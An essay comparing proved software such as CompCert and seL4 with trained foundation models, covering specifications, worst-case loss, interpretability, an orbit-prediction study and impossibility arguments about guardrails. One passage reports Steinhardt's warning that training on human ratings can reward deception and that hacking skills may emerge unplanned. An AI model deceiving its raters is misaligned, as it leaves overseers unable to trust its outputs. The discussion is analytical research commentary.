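# Data-driven and theory-driven AI: can foundation models be trusted without correctness guarantees?

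## What a correctness guarantee is and how a foundation model is made

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on a broad body of data and that they or others then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are the best-known kind. Such a model is data-driven in the sense that its behaviour comes from fitting examples, not from written instructions for answering each question. Engineers build a theory-driven system from stated principles and can derive from them what the system will do before they switch it on.

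Ordinary software is nearer the theory-driven end, since a programmer chose each line for a reason, and people have proved that a small part of it does what it should. Foundation models come with no such proof, yet people now let them write and run software, consult them about illnesses and contracts, and give them access to accounts and files. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) named these models in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* and conceded there that "we cannot characterize whether the foundation is trustworthy or not". To judge how much the missing proof matters, we need to know what a proof provides.

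### A sorting routine, proved and trained

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. For a routine that sorts lists of numbers, it has two clauses. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Both clauses are necessary, because a routine that always returns an empty list would satisfy the first, and one that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the second.

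Insertion sort is one way to sort a list. It works from left to right, taking the next item in each round and swapping it leftwards until the neighbour on its left is no larger or there is none. The proof that this works uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every round keeps true. The invariant here is that the first k items are in order, where k is the number of items processed so far, and that the whole list is a rearrangement of the original.

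At the start k is 1, and the invariant holds because a single item is already in order and nothing has moved. Suppose it holds for some k, and the routine takes item k + 1. Swapping two neighbours never adds or loses an item, so the list is still a rearrangement of the original. When the swapping stops, the items that the new item has passed are larger than it, the items still to its left are no larger, and all those other items were already in order among themselves. So the first k + 1 items are in order. Each round makes at most k swaps and raises k by one, so the loop must end. When k reaches the length of the list, the invariant is the same as the specification.

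This argument doesn't depend on which numbers are in the list or how many there are, so it covers every list, including those nobody will ever try. A correctness guarantee is a proof like this one, showing that a system meets its specification on every input that the stated assumptions allow. This proof assumes that the comparison behaves like an ordering. The floating-point numbers in ordinary computers include a value called "not a number" that is neither smaller nor larger than any other value, so the theorem doesn't apply to lists that contain it.

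Formal verification does the same for real systems using mathematical methods, usually with a computer checking the result. Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), check every step of a formal proof. Programmers can verify a finished program, but the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought this was the wrong order. In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, he told programmers to let proof and program grow "hand in hand", and to write no loop without stating its invariant and proving that it ends. A program built this way, in steps that each preserve the specification, is correct by construction.

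Dijkstra thought testing was a poor substitute for proof. In *On the reliability of programs*, he gave the example of a machine at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and trying each of them once, at 2¹⁴ a second, would take 30,000 years. He famously concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, since one can try them all. This exception is narrow in practice because a finite set of inputs can still be too large to test, as it was for the multiplier. Even a list of ten 32-bit numbers can take 2³²⁰ forms. Random testing can give a statistical guarantee, which is a bound on how often the system fails that holds with a stated confidence for inputs drawn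 from the same distribution as the test inputs.

A neural network can also be trained to sort. It is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer feeds it shuffled lists, compares its outputs with the sorted versions, and adjusts the weights until the two match. Suppose the network then sorts a million new lists without a mistake. It may well sort all lists correctly, but the developer never chose an invariant, and nobody can tell from inspecting the weights why the output should be in order. The only evidence is a million successes on lists of a certain kind. If those lists had up to twenty items and few repeats, a list with fifty items or many repeats falls outside that evidence. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and those it receives in use.

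There is no good reason to train a network to sort, because a routine that has been proved correct fits in a few lines. People train networks for tasks like summarising a contract, where nobody knows how to write the routine or the full specification.

### How a foundation model is made

A foundation model is made in the same way as the trained sorter, but on a much larger scale. Developers first choose an architecture, the fixed form of the function whose weights will be set by training. For language, this is usually a Transformer, a stack of layers that compute each word's representation using those of other words in the text. Its arithmetic suits chips that do many operations in parallel. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, has 175 billion weights, which started as random numbers.

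The data are large amounts of text, images or code. Labelling them all by hand would cost too much, and self-supervised learning makes this unnecessary by taking the training task from the data themselves. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a model filling the gap in "I like ___ sprouts". Most language models are trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it.

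A loss function turns performance on this task into a single number that training is to make small. For a text of N words w₁, …, w_N and weights θ, it is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

which is the average, over all positions t, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6.

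Gradient descent lowers the loss. Calculus supplies the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and the training program takes a small step, of a size that η sets, the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

It then repeats this process with many new batches of text. None of these steps contains an instruction about grammar, arithmetic or honesty.

This pretraining yields a model that continues text, and further training turns it into an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers continue gradient descent on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, and each gets a score, such as a human rating or whether a piece of code passes its tests. This score replaces the next-word loss, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods change the model's parameters but not its architecture.

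Bommasani and colleagues use the word emergence to mean that "the behavior of a system is implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". By this definition, nearly everything a foundation model does is emergent, though some writers reserve the word for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. The prime example Bommasani and colleagues give is in-context learning. GPT-3 can perform a new task described in its prompt, the text a user supplies, without any change to its weights. Its developers had neither trained it specifically for this nor expected it. The same report warns that when many products rest on one model, each adapted version inherits the original's flaws.

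### What proof has delivered in ordinary software

Correctness guarantees exist for programs of useful size, and people have searched them for flaws. One of the most closely examined is for CompCert, a compiler, which translates programs written in the C language into instructions for a processor. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) states roughly that if CompCert translates a source program S into machine code C without reporting an error, and S runs with observable behaviour B, then C also runs with behaviour B, provided that B is not a case of "going wrong". Observable behaviour means whether the program ends and what inputs and outputs it has while running. Because the theorem covers only translations that finish without an error, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, as Leroy remarks, but be useless. The theorem also doesn't apply to a source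 program that reads past the end of an array, because that counts as going wrong.

CompCert worked in 14 passes. Its development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, about 76 per cent of which were the correctness proof. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled code ran on average only 12 per cent slower than that of GCC, a standard free compiler, at its second level of optimisation. Leroy did not have to prove every algorithm correct. CompCert assigns variables to the processor's registers with an unverified heuristic, then runs a small verified checker, which stops the compilation if the heuristic has given the same place to two variables that need separate ones.

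Two years later, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported an outside test. The researchers wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another open-source compiler. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and produced wrong code without warning on others.

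Csmith found bugs in CompCert too, but they were in unproved code or in the proof's assumptions. Six wrong-code bugs were in the front end, in code that no proof covered; one of them made a comparison of −1 with a truth value return false instead of true. Two more came from instructions that tried to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory through a field only 16 bits wide. The formal model of the PowerPC processor lacked the limit on the field, so CompCert could produce bad code even though the proof was sound. (The assembler, a later tool in the chain, caught the error.) About six CPU-years of testing found no bugs in the middle of the compiler, where the optimisations happen and where Csmith had found bugs in all the other compilers. As Dijkstra's remark implies, this result alone cannot establish that the optimisations are free of bugs. The proof establishes that if its premises are true, and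 Csmith helps to check those premises.

Those premises make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to work by Rushby in 1981 and divides the base into formal models of components (such as a processor), components with no formal model (such as an operating system) and the tools that check proofs. For CompCert, Leroy lists the formal meanings given to C and PowerPC code, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the software that turns Coq definitions into a running program, and the Coq proof assistant itself. He was least concerned about Coq and thought the formal meanings were the most delicate part. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, and mention one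 that let users prove a falsehood using a data type with more than 255 cases. But they think it highly unlikely that an honest developer would accidentally trigger such a bug in a way that let a faulty optimisation through unnoticed.

The French firm Framatome uses CompCert to compile reactor-protection software. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes the process. Engineers draw a diagram of function blocks, and a generator turns it into C. A separate verifier, which shares no code with the generator, checks every block and connection against the diagram. CompCert runs only after this check, and its unproven extensions are forbidden. CompCert's correctness theorem is one piece of evidence in the product's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The compiled code was slow at copying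 small data structures because of a step that unverified code carried out and CompCert's optimisations never touched. Berard and Kreckel's remedy includes a proved replacement for that step, which speeds up the code and shrinks the trusted base.

An operating-system kernel is a harder case, because it has full control of the hardware and a fault in it can compromise all the software that runs on it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the C code of such a kernel behaves only as an abstract specification allows, whatever the programs running on it do, even malicious ones. The method is the same as in the sorting proof, but on a much larger scale. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. As long as the theorem's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, follows a null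 pointer or enters an infinite loop.

Student projects and a port to another processor had found 16 defects in the seL4 kernel before the main verification work began. Verification found another 144. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The proof took 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size and is worthwhile only for something that many people will reuse. AI systems can now write some proofs about software, which may change when verification is worthwhile.

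Klein and colleagues raise and accept the cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the code, uses simpler concepts, and rules out whole classes of error.

The 2009 theorem also assumed, among other things, that the C compiler, 600 lines of assembler and the hardware worked correctly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counts 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C as verified; the rest is start-up code. According to Heiser, another tool now proves that the compiled binary matches what the proof assumes about the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted, and the kernel has been running in production electric cars since 2024. The seL4 project has more recently announced a proof that the kernel stops programs from learning information without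 authorisation on 64-bit Arm processors. But the proofs cover only a single processor core and don't rule out leaks through timing. seL4's *Verified Configurations* leave out the start-up code, the debugging interfaces and the address translation for devices. Heiser also warns that the guarantees no longer hold if the hardware misbehaves.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines how often such leftover assumptions fail. It covers three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.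 In more than eight months they found no bugs in the proved protocols, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, as Fonseca and colleagues say, but the pattern matches CompCert's.

The individual bugs are fairly ordinary. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from a network connection returns a whole request, so the server threw an error and crashed when only part of a request arrived. Chapar's algorithms depend on a world model, a mathematical description of a system's surroundings used to prove what its actions can cause. In that model the network is reliable, but the actual servers communicated over a protocol that can drop and repeat packets. A repeated packet could overwrite newer data with older data, so that a client saw the reply to a message but not the message itself. More seriously, two faults in IronFleet's tools could make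 the verifier accept incorrect programs. Since the bugs clustered at the interfaces, in components of typically a few hundred lines, Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only what surrounds the proved code and detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

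## Why a trained model is not correct by construction

The proofs of CompCert and seL4 started from a specification and from code that people had written piece by piece. A language model comes with neither, so it is tempting to conclude that nobody could build one to be correct. That conclusion rests on four premises, and some of them are much stronger than others:

1. Many tasks have no specification, so there is nothing to prove.
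2. Training lowers the average loss on a sample, whereas correctness is a claim about every input.
3. The weights do not divide into parts with known duties, so nobody can assemble a proof from proofs about the parts.
4. A model that predicts well may still have learned the wrong rule.

### Tasks without a specification

Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). For the part of a self-driving car that recognises people, the property is missing. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". That leaves out someone in a wheelchair, so an engineer might write "person" instead, but no formula picks out the arrays of pixels that show a person. *Using Machine Learning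 Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining a person by legs, arms, torso and head requires defining those parts too, which it calls a grounding problem.

Engineers instead have the training data, which *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes as an implicit specification without mathematical precision. A hundred thousand labelled photographs of cats specify the right answer only for those photographs.

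Seshia and colleagues reply that one can specify the behaviour of the whole car instead of the recogniser. The car should keep a minimum distance from every object, which is easy to state precisely. The testing toolkit in *VERIFAI* (2019) takes this approach, judging a perception component by its effect on the system around it. This is a good answer where the harm is a collision, but it helps much less with advice about a marriage or a contract, where nobody knows what to measure.

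Some developers of language models publish what they call specifications, which set out principles and rules for the model's behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how far such documents determine what a model should do. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models answered, and their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

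The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own document, with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges. The judges faulted all five answers in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1 per cent of scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly with one another. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other. Any two judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may be error by the judges, but much of it came from different readings of the same wording, which the two clauses for sorting do not allow.

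The premise is weaker than it looks, though, because it is about tasks rather than models. Someone who asks a chatbot for a sorting routine has a complete specification for the answer. A partial specification, such as a list of actions an agent must never take, can be precise even when a complete one can't be written.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a specification does exist. The loss that training lowers is still an average, and György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, set it beside the quantity that correctness requires. Let ℓ be 1 when a model with weights θ gives a wrong answer to x and 0 when it gives a right one. Then

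average loss: L(θ) = E[ℓ(x, θ)], for x drawn from some distribution

worst-case loss: L*(θ) = sup ℓ(x, θ), over all allowed x

A correct model has a worst-case loss of zero. A low average loss over a distribution of inputs limits how often the model is wrong on inputs from that distribution, but the model's worst-case loss can still be 1.

György and colleagues give the example of comparing two m-bit numbers. The rules "left is greater than or equal to right" and "left is greater than right" differ only when the numbers are equal, which has a probability of 2⁻ᵐ for random pairs. With 32-bit numbers, that is one pair in 4.3 billion, so a million random examples have about one chance in 4,300 of including a tie. Without a tie, the examples fit both rules, and no learning method can determine which one produced them. They prove that with fewer than 2ᵐ⁻¹ random examples, every learner has at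 least a one-in-four chance of failing on one of the two rules. The wrong rule's average error is negligible, but if a program must approve payments up to and including a limit, the wrong rule rejects a payment equal to the limit.

This result applies to random examples, and a teacher who knows the rule can choose far fewer. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on d binary inputs, a class that includes both comparisons, a maximum-margin classifier can learn the exact rule from some set of at most 2d + 2 examples. This standard classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Two 32-bit numbers make d = 64, so 130 well-chosen examples are enough for this method, while two billion random ones may not be. The set works only for that rule and that method, and György and colleagues expect a neural network trained on so few examples to do badly.

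*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that an ensemble of two-layer networks can, with high probability, learn to carry out binary addition and multiplication without error. The number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. The method splits the algorithm into small instructions, trains the networks on those, and applies the trained networks repeatedly. The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, and the researchers had to know the algorithm to write the training examples.

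Trained models can come close to exact reasoning without reaching it. György and colleagues trained a transformer to solve small logic puzzles by writing out each step of the deduction. It scored 1.0 on puzzles of the kind it had trained on and 0.999 on puzzles from a different generator, where models trained to give only the answer had failed. They acknowledge the opposing view that ordinary training may remove mistakes until systems are logically sound for all practical purposes. They reply that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. That argument depends on high stakes, and it doesn't show that the remaining errors can't become rare enough for most uses.

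### Weights without known duties

The seL4 proof could proceed operation by operation because the kernel's programmers had given each function a job. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, describe this as normal engineering: at almost every stage, designers break a system into elements whose roles are more or less clear. People who train a component think about it end to end and don't expect it to have meaningful parts, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and nothing in the next-word loss rewards keeping one job in one place. Researchers can try to verify a network after training, but without the structure that a programmer would have supplied.

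We can know what a transformer's weights do if someone writes the program first. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations inside a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into weights. *TracrBench* (2024) includes a sorting routine that counts, for each item, how many items in the list are smaller, then moves the item to the position given by that count. For the list 7, 2, 5, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the output is 2, 5, 7.

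The proof is as short as the one for insertion sort. If all n items differ, the counts are the numbers from 0 to n − 1, each exactly once, so every position receives one item and larger items go further right. Equal items would get equal counts, so the routine first adds a tiny amount to each item according to its place in the list. These additions must be smaller than the gap between any two unequal items, and the programmer has to fix a maximum length for the list.

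The proof also applies to the compiled transformer if Tracr compiles the program correctly, so Tracr is part of the trusted base. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that the compiler encodes comparisons between items as attention matrices, stores functions with finitely many inputs as lookup tables and approximates continuous functions to a required accuracy. The restrictions are severe, since variables must be categorical and attention must be all or nothing (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026). The larger limitation is that somebody has to write the program, which rules out tasks like summarising a contract.

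Two lines of work try to keep some of the benefits of correctness by construction while still training the model. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes "Transformer Programs", which are trained by gradient descent under constraints strict enough that the result can be translated into readable code. A person could then try to prove that code correct, but training doesn't guarantee that it is. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains an existing language model to reproduce a compiled algorithm internally. Because this step relies on training, the proof about the compiled version doesn't carry over to the language model.

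### The orbit experiment

Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are two masses and r is the distance between them. Both accounts predict where a planet will be next month, but only Newton's applies to cannonballs and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

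The researchers simulated solar systems of one to ten planets using Newtonian mechanics and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. This gave 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens, the units of data the model processes. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. On solar systems outside the training set, its R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

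The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the strength of the force on a planet. They gave it correct values for 9,000 two-body systems, plus two values from each of 1,000 test systems, and had it fill in the rest. Next they ran symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its answers. The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

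To check whether the test was simply too hard, Vafa and colleagues repeated it with an "oracle", a simple method that predicts from the most similar known cases but has access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers all five times. They also fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended on those same quantities. The transformer often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. In a smaller trial, three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also made mostly poor force predictions. The prompt included ten correct values per solar system but didn't identify the numbers as forces.

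A second experiment, with the board game Othello, suggests how this happens. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting a legal move requires only enough information about the board to determine which moves are legal, and the model seems to have learned roughly that much.

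Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models rely on task-specific heuristics instead of one general law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the question was whether models have made this leap so far, not whether they can. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* concludes more broadly in its headline that AI models aren't ready to make scientific discoveries, but an experiment on a small orbit predictor can't support that conclusion.

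In the main reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting representation, so neighbouring bins began as unrelated as distant ones. In the trained model, the best linear readout of position from these representations reached an R² of only about 0.86, and without accurate positions a model can't work out distances, let alone an inverse-square force. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not compound.

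They then varied how many past positions the transformer could see. With 100, the parameters of the planet's ellipse could be read off its internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, which is all that Newton's equation needs, the force could be read off better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999. The first model had learned something like Kepler's account and the second something like Newton's. Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that world models are not unique, since several can fit the same narrow task, and suggests training on more varied tasks.

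So a transformer trained on orbits can learn to represent the force, given the right set-up. But the reply's results also support the premise they seem to contradict. The Keplerian model predicted orbits better than the Newtonian one because it handled noise better, so a developer who looked only at prediction error would have picked the model that represented force less well. Liu and colleagues also had to know Newton's law to choose a window of two positions and to look for force inside the network. And finding a quantity in a network's activity doesn't establish that the model would apply it to a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested with fine-tuning.

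More recent results on physical prediction are mixed. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that video models trained only to predict pixels reproduce physical laws to varying degrees. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that small local errors in their models' outputs added up in one direction. The spread of a quantity such as energy over many paths was therefore wrong, even though each generated path could look plausible. Checking single outputs would not catch this fault.

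### Properties built into a network

Some networks satisfy a specification whatever weights training gives them, because their architecture rules out violations. In a monotone network, raising a chosen input never lowers the output. Each layer forms weighted sums and passes them through a function that never decreases, so forbidding negative weights is enough to guarantee this. A lender could use such a network to ensure that a higher income never reduces an applicant's credit score. But the network can't represent an input that helps up to a point and then does harm, such as the dose of a drug. If it uses the common activation function max(0, x), it can't represent a benefit that levels off either.

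A Lipschitz-bounded network limits how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, and the product of these factors is a valid bound L on how much the whole network can stretch it. If the winning class leads by m, a change to the input smaller than m/(2L) moves every class score by less than m/2, so the answer stays the same. But the bound also prevents the scores from changing sharply where the right answer does.

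A symmetric network gives the same output when its inputs differ only in a way that shouldn't matter. For example, if f(x₁, …, xₙ) = h(g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ)), the order of the inputs can't affect the result, because it doesn't affect the sum. This suits a set of measurements but not a sentence, because the network would give the same output for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". György and colleagues note that building in symmetries can also reduce the number of examples a network needs.

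An output layer can also enforce a constraint directly, for example by clipping a dose to a permitted range or ruling out any next token that would break the grammar of a file format. For the trained sorter, a last layer that can only rearrange its inputs would guarantee the second clause of the specification, that no item goes missing, but would not prove that the items are in ascending order. This method requires a constraint that a formula can express, so it can ensure that a file is correctly formatted without ensuring that the statements in it are true.

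The correctness guarantees of monotonicity, Lipschitz bounds and symmetry cover every input, but they are narrow. A network that returns the same number for every input satisfies all three, much as a compiler that rejects every program satisfies CompCert's theorem.

### Hand-written systems surprise people too

The comparison so far has made ordinary software look more rigorous than it is, since nearly all of it runs without a proof. The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that proof would ever matter much for software. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, teach it and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They also thought that specifications of real systems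 were too long and changeable to resemble theorems.

James Fetzer's reply, *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), shared their doubts but rejected this reason for them, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether anyone reads or approves of it. Fetzer argued instead that verification is limited because a proof concerns an abstract machine, whereas a running program is a physical process. Only observation can support the claim that the hardware behaves like the abstraction.

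Proof assistants have since answered much of the 1979 objection because they check the steps that nobody wants to read, though people still have to read the specification. Fetzer's point still holds, as when CompCert's processor model lacked a limit on a 16-bit field. Verified software therefore also depends partly on evidence from tests. But a proof confines the doubt to a list of premises that outsiders can test, as the Csmith researchers did, while doubt about a trained model extends to nearly everything it does.

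Harel and colleagues argue, however, that many of the hardest problems with autonomous machines would remain even if engineers wrote every line by hand, or if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning. A valet-parking robot may find a child left in a car or a pet asleep under one, and its designers can't list every such situation beforehand. A delivery vehicle may repeat its route so precisely that it wears a track in the grass, which no requirement forbids because nobody thought of it. I find this persuasive about specifications, but it doesn't address the point about parts, where Harel and colleagues themselves contrast machine learning with conventional design.

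Trained models can also surprise people in a way that hand-written ones rarely do. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses the word emergence in the narrower sense of changes in kind that come with scale. He cites GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared with a 30-fold increase in size. A programmer who wants a program to do arithmetic has to add code that a reviewer can read, but no one writes such code for an ability that appears with scale. Steinhardt warned that hacking skills could appear this way before anyone had prepared for their misuse, and that training on human ratings makes deception both more rewarding and, as models improve, more feasible. Institutions that take years to respond would then be too slow. The argument holds even if some abilities appear gradually, as long as developers can't tell from the design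 which abilities a larger model will have.

### Language models and current training methods

For a general-purpose assistant, the missing specification is the hardest obstacle to remove. It comes from what people ask for, so a hand-written assistant would face it too, and better training won't produce a formal definition of good advice. It is also the easiest obstacle to avoid, by limiting a correctness claim to tasks or prohibitions that someone can state precisely.

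The lack of known parts comes from current training methods. Compiled transformers have such parts, and Transformer Programs keep some of them through training, but nobody has built a competitive language model with either method. The gap between average and worst case also depends partly on the training method. An average over random examples can't prove that a model is correct on every input, but chosen examples and step-by-step training can close the gap for algorithms that people already know. A model may also learn the wrong rule, because several rules can fit good predictions on a narrow task, whatever the architecture. Wider training and a suitable architecture can rule out some of them, and language models do train on very varied text, but a developer can't tell from the prediction score alone which rules remain.

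A neural network can be correct by construction, but a language model made by today's methods is not. Undecidability is not the reason, because it applies to hand-written programs as well.

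## Whether impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee

A question is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Several recent papers use undecidability to argue that no one can ever guarantee the safety of advanced AI. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites such limits as evidence that we can't solve alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend, though it grants that narrow versions of the problem may be solvable under restricted conditions. The theorems behind these arguments are mostly old and correct. Whether they rule out a guarantee depends on which systems the guarantee has to cover.

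### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a checker could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program p and runs the checker to find out whether p stops when given its own text. G loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When G is given its own text, it stops exactly when the checker's answer is no, which makes that answer wrong, so no such checker can exist.

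Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text.

If a procedure could decide whether a program has the property of never returning an odd number, it could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w and then returns 1, and apply the procedure to it. If M runs forever, the new program never returns anything, so it has the property. If M stops, the new program returns 1 and lacks the property. Similar constructions work for every other non-trivial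 property.

A program with the single line `return 2 * n`, where n is a whole number, always returns an even number, because 2n is divisible by 2. This argument proves a non-trivial property of the program's behaviour for infinitely many inputs. It doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because it is about one program. (The output is also even if unsigned 32-bit arithmetic overflows, because the machine then returns the remainder of 2n after division by 2³², and both 2n and 2³² are even.) Rice wrote in 1953 that although no general method exists, "there will exist special methods for particular functions". The proofs of CompCert and seL4 are special methods in this sense.

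Some safe programs may have no proof that they are safe. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with a computer-checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic is unable to prove some true statements, and some of those statements are about programs. A designer who wants a guarantee has to avoid programs that can't be proved safe.

### The NIST argument about guardrails

Guardrails are the filters, rules and other controls meant to stop a chatbot from answering requests its operator forbids. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that no finite set of guardrails can be robust. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

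Let Γ be the set of prompts that an operator's policy blocks. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. Vassilev's theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for all p

so the checker accepts no proof of it. For a prompt x in Γ and a whole number n, the statement T in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", with length measured in bits.

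There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Γ is infinite, since one can always lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless text. So T is true of infinitely many prompts. Now suppose a program goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs in order of length, and outputs the first x for which C accepts a proof of T. The number n takes up about log₂ n bits of this program, and the rest has a fixed length. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits long and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If the search succeeded, this program would output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. So C accepts no proof of T for any x.

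This part of the argument is sound if a program can list the prompts in Γ. Vassilev then infers that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy and make the system give out harmful information, but this doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about how long a program has to be to print x, not about whether x is harmful or whether the guardrails stop it. And x comes from Γ, which by definition contains only prompts that the policy blocks.

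A guard that refuses every prompt is a counterexample. It has a single rule and the theorem applies to it, yet no harmful prompt gets through. A slightly more useful guard would accept only a hundred fixed questions whose answers people had checked, and it would also let no harmful prompt through.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, where prompts have a maximum length. This version has the same gap, and its proof includes a case in which short programs can print every blocked prompt. T is false in that case, so a checker's inability to prove it is not a limitation.

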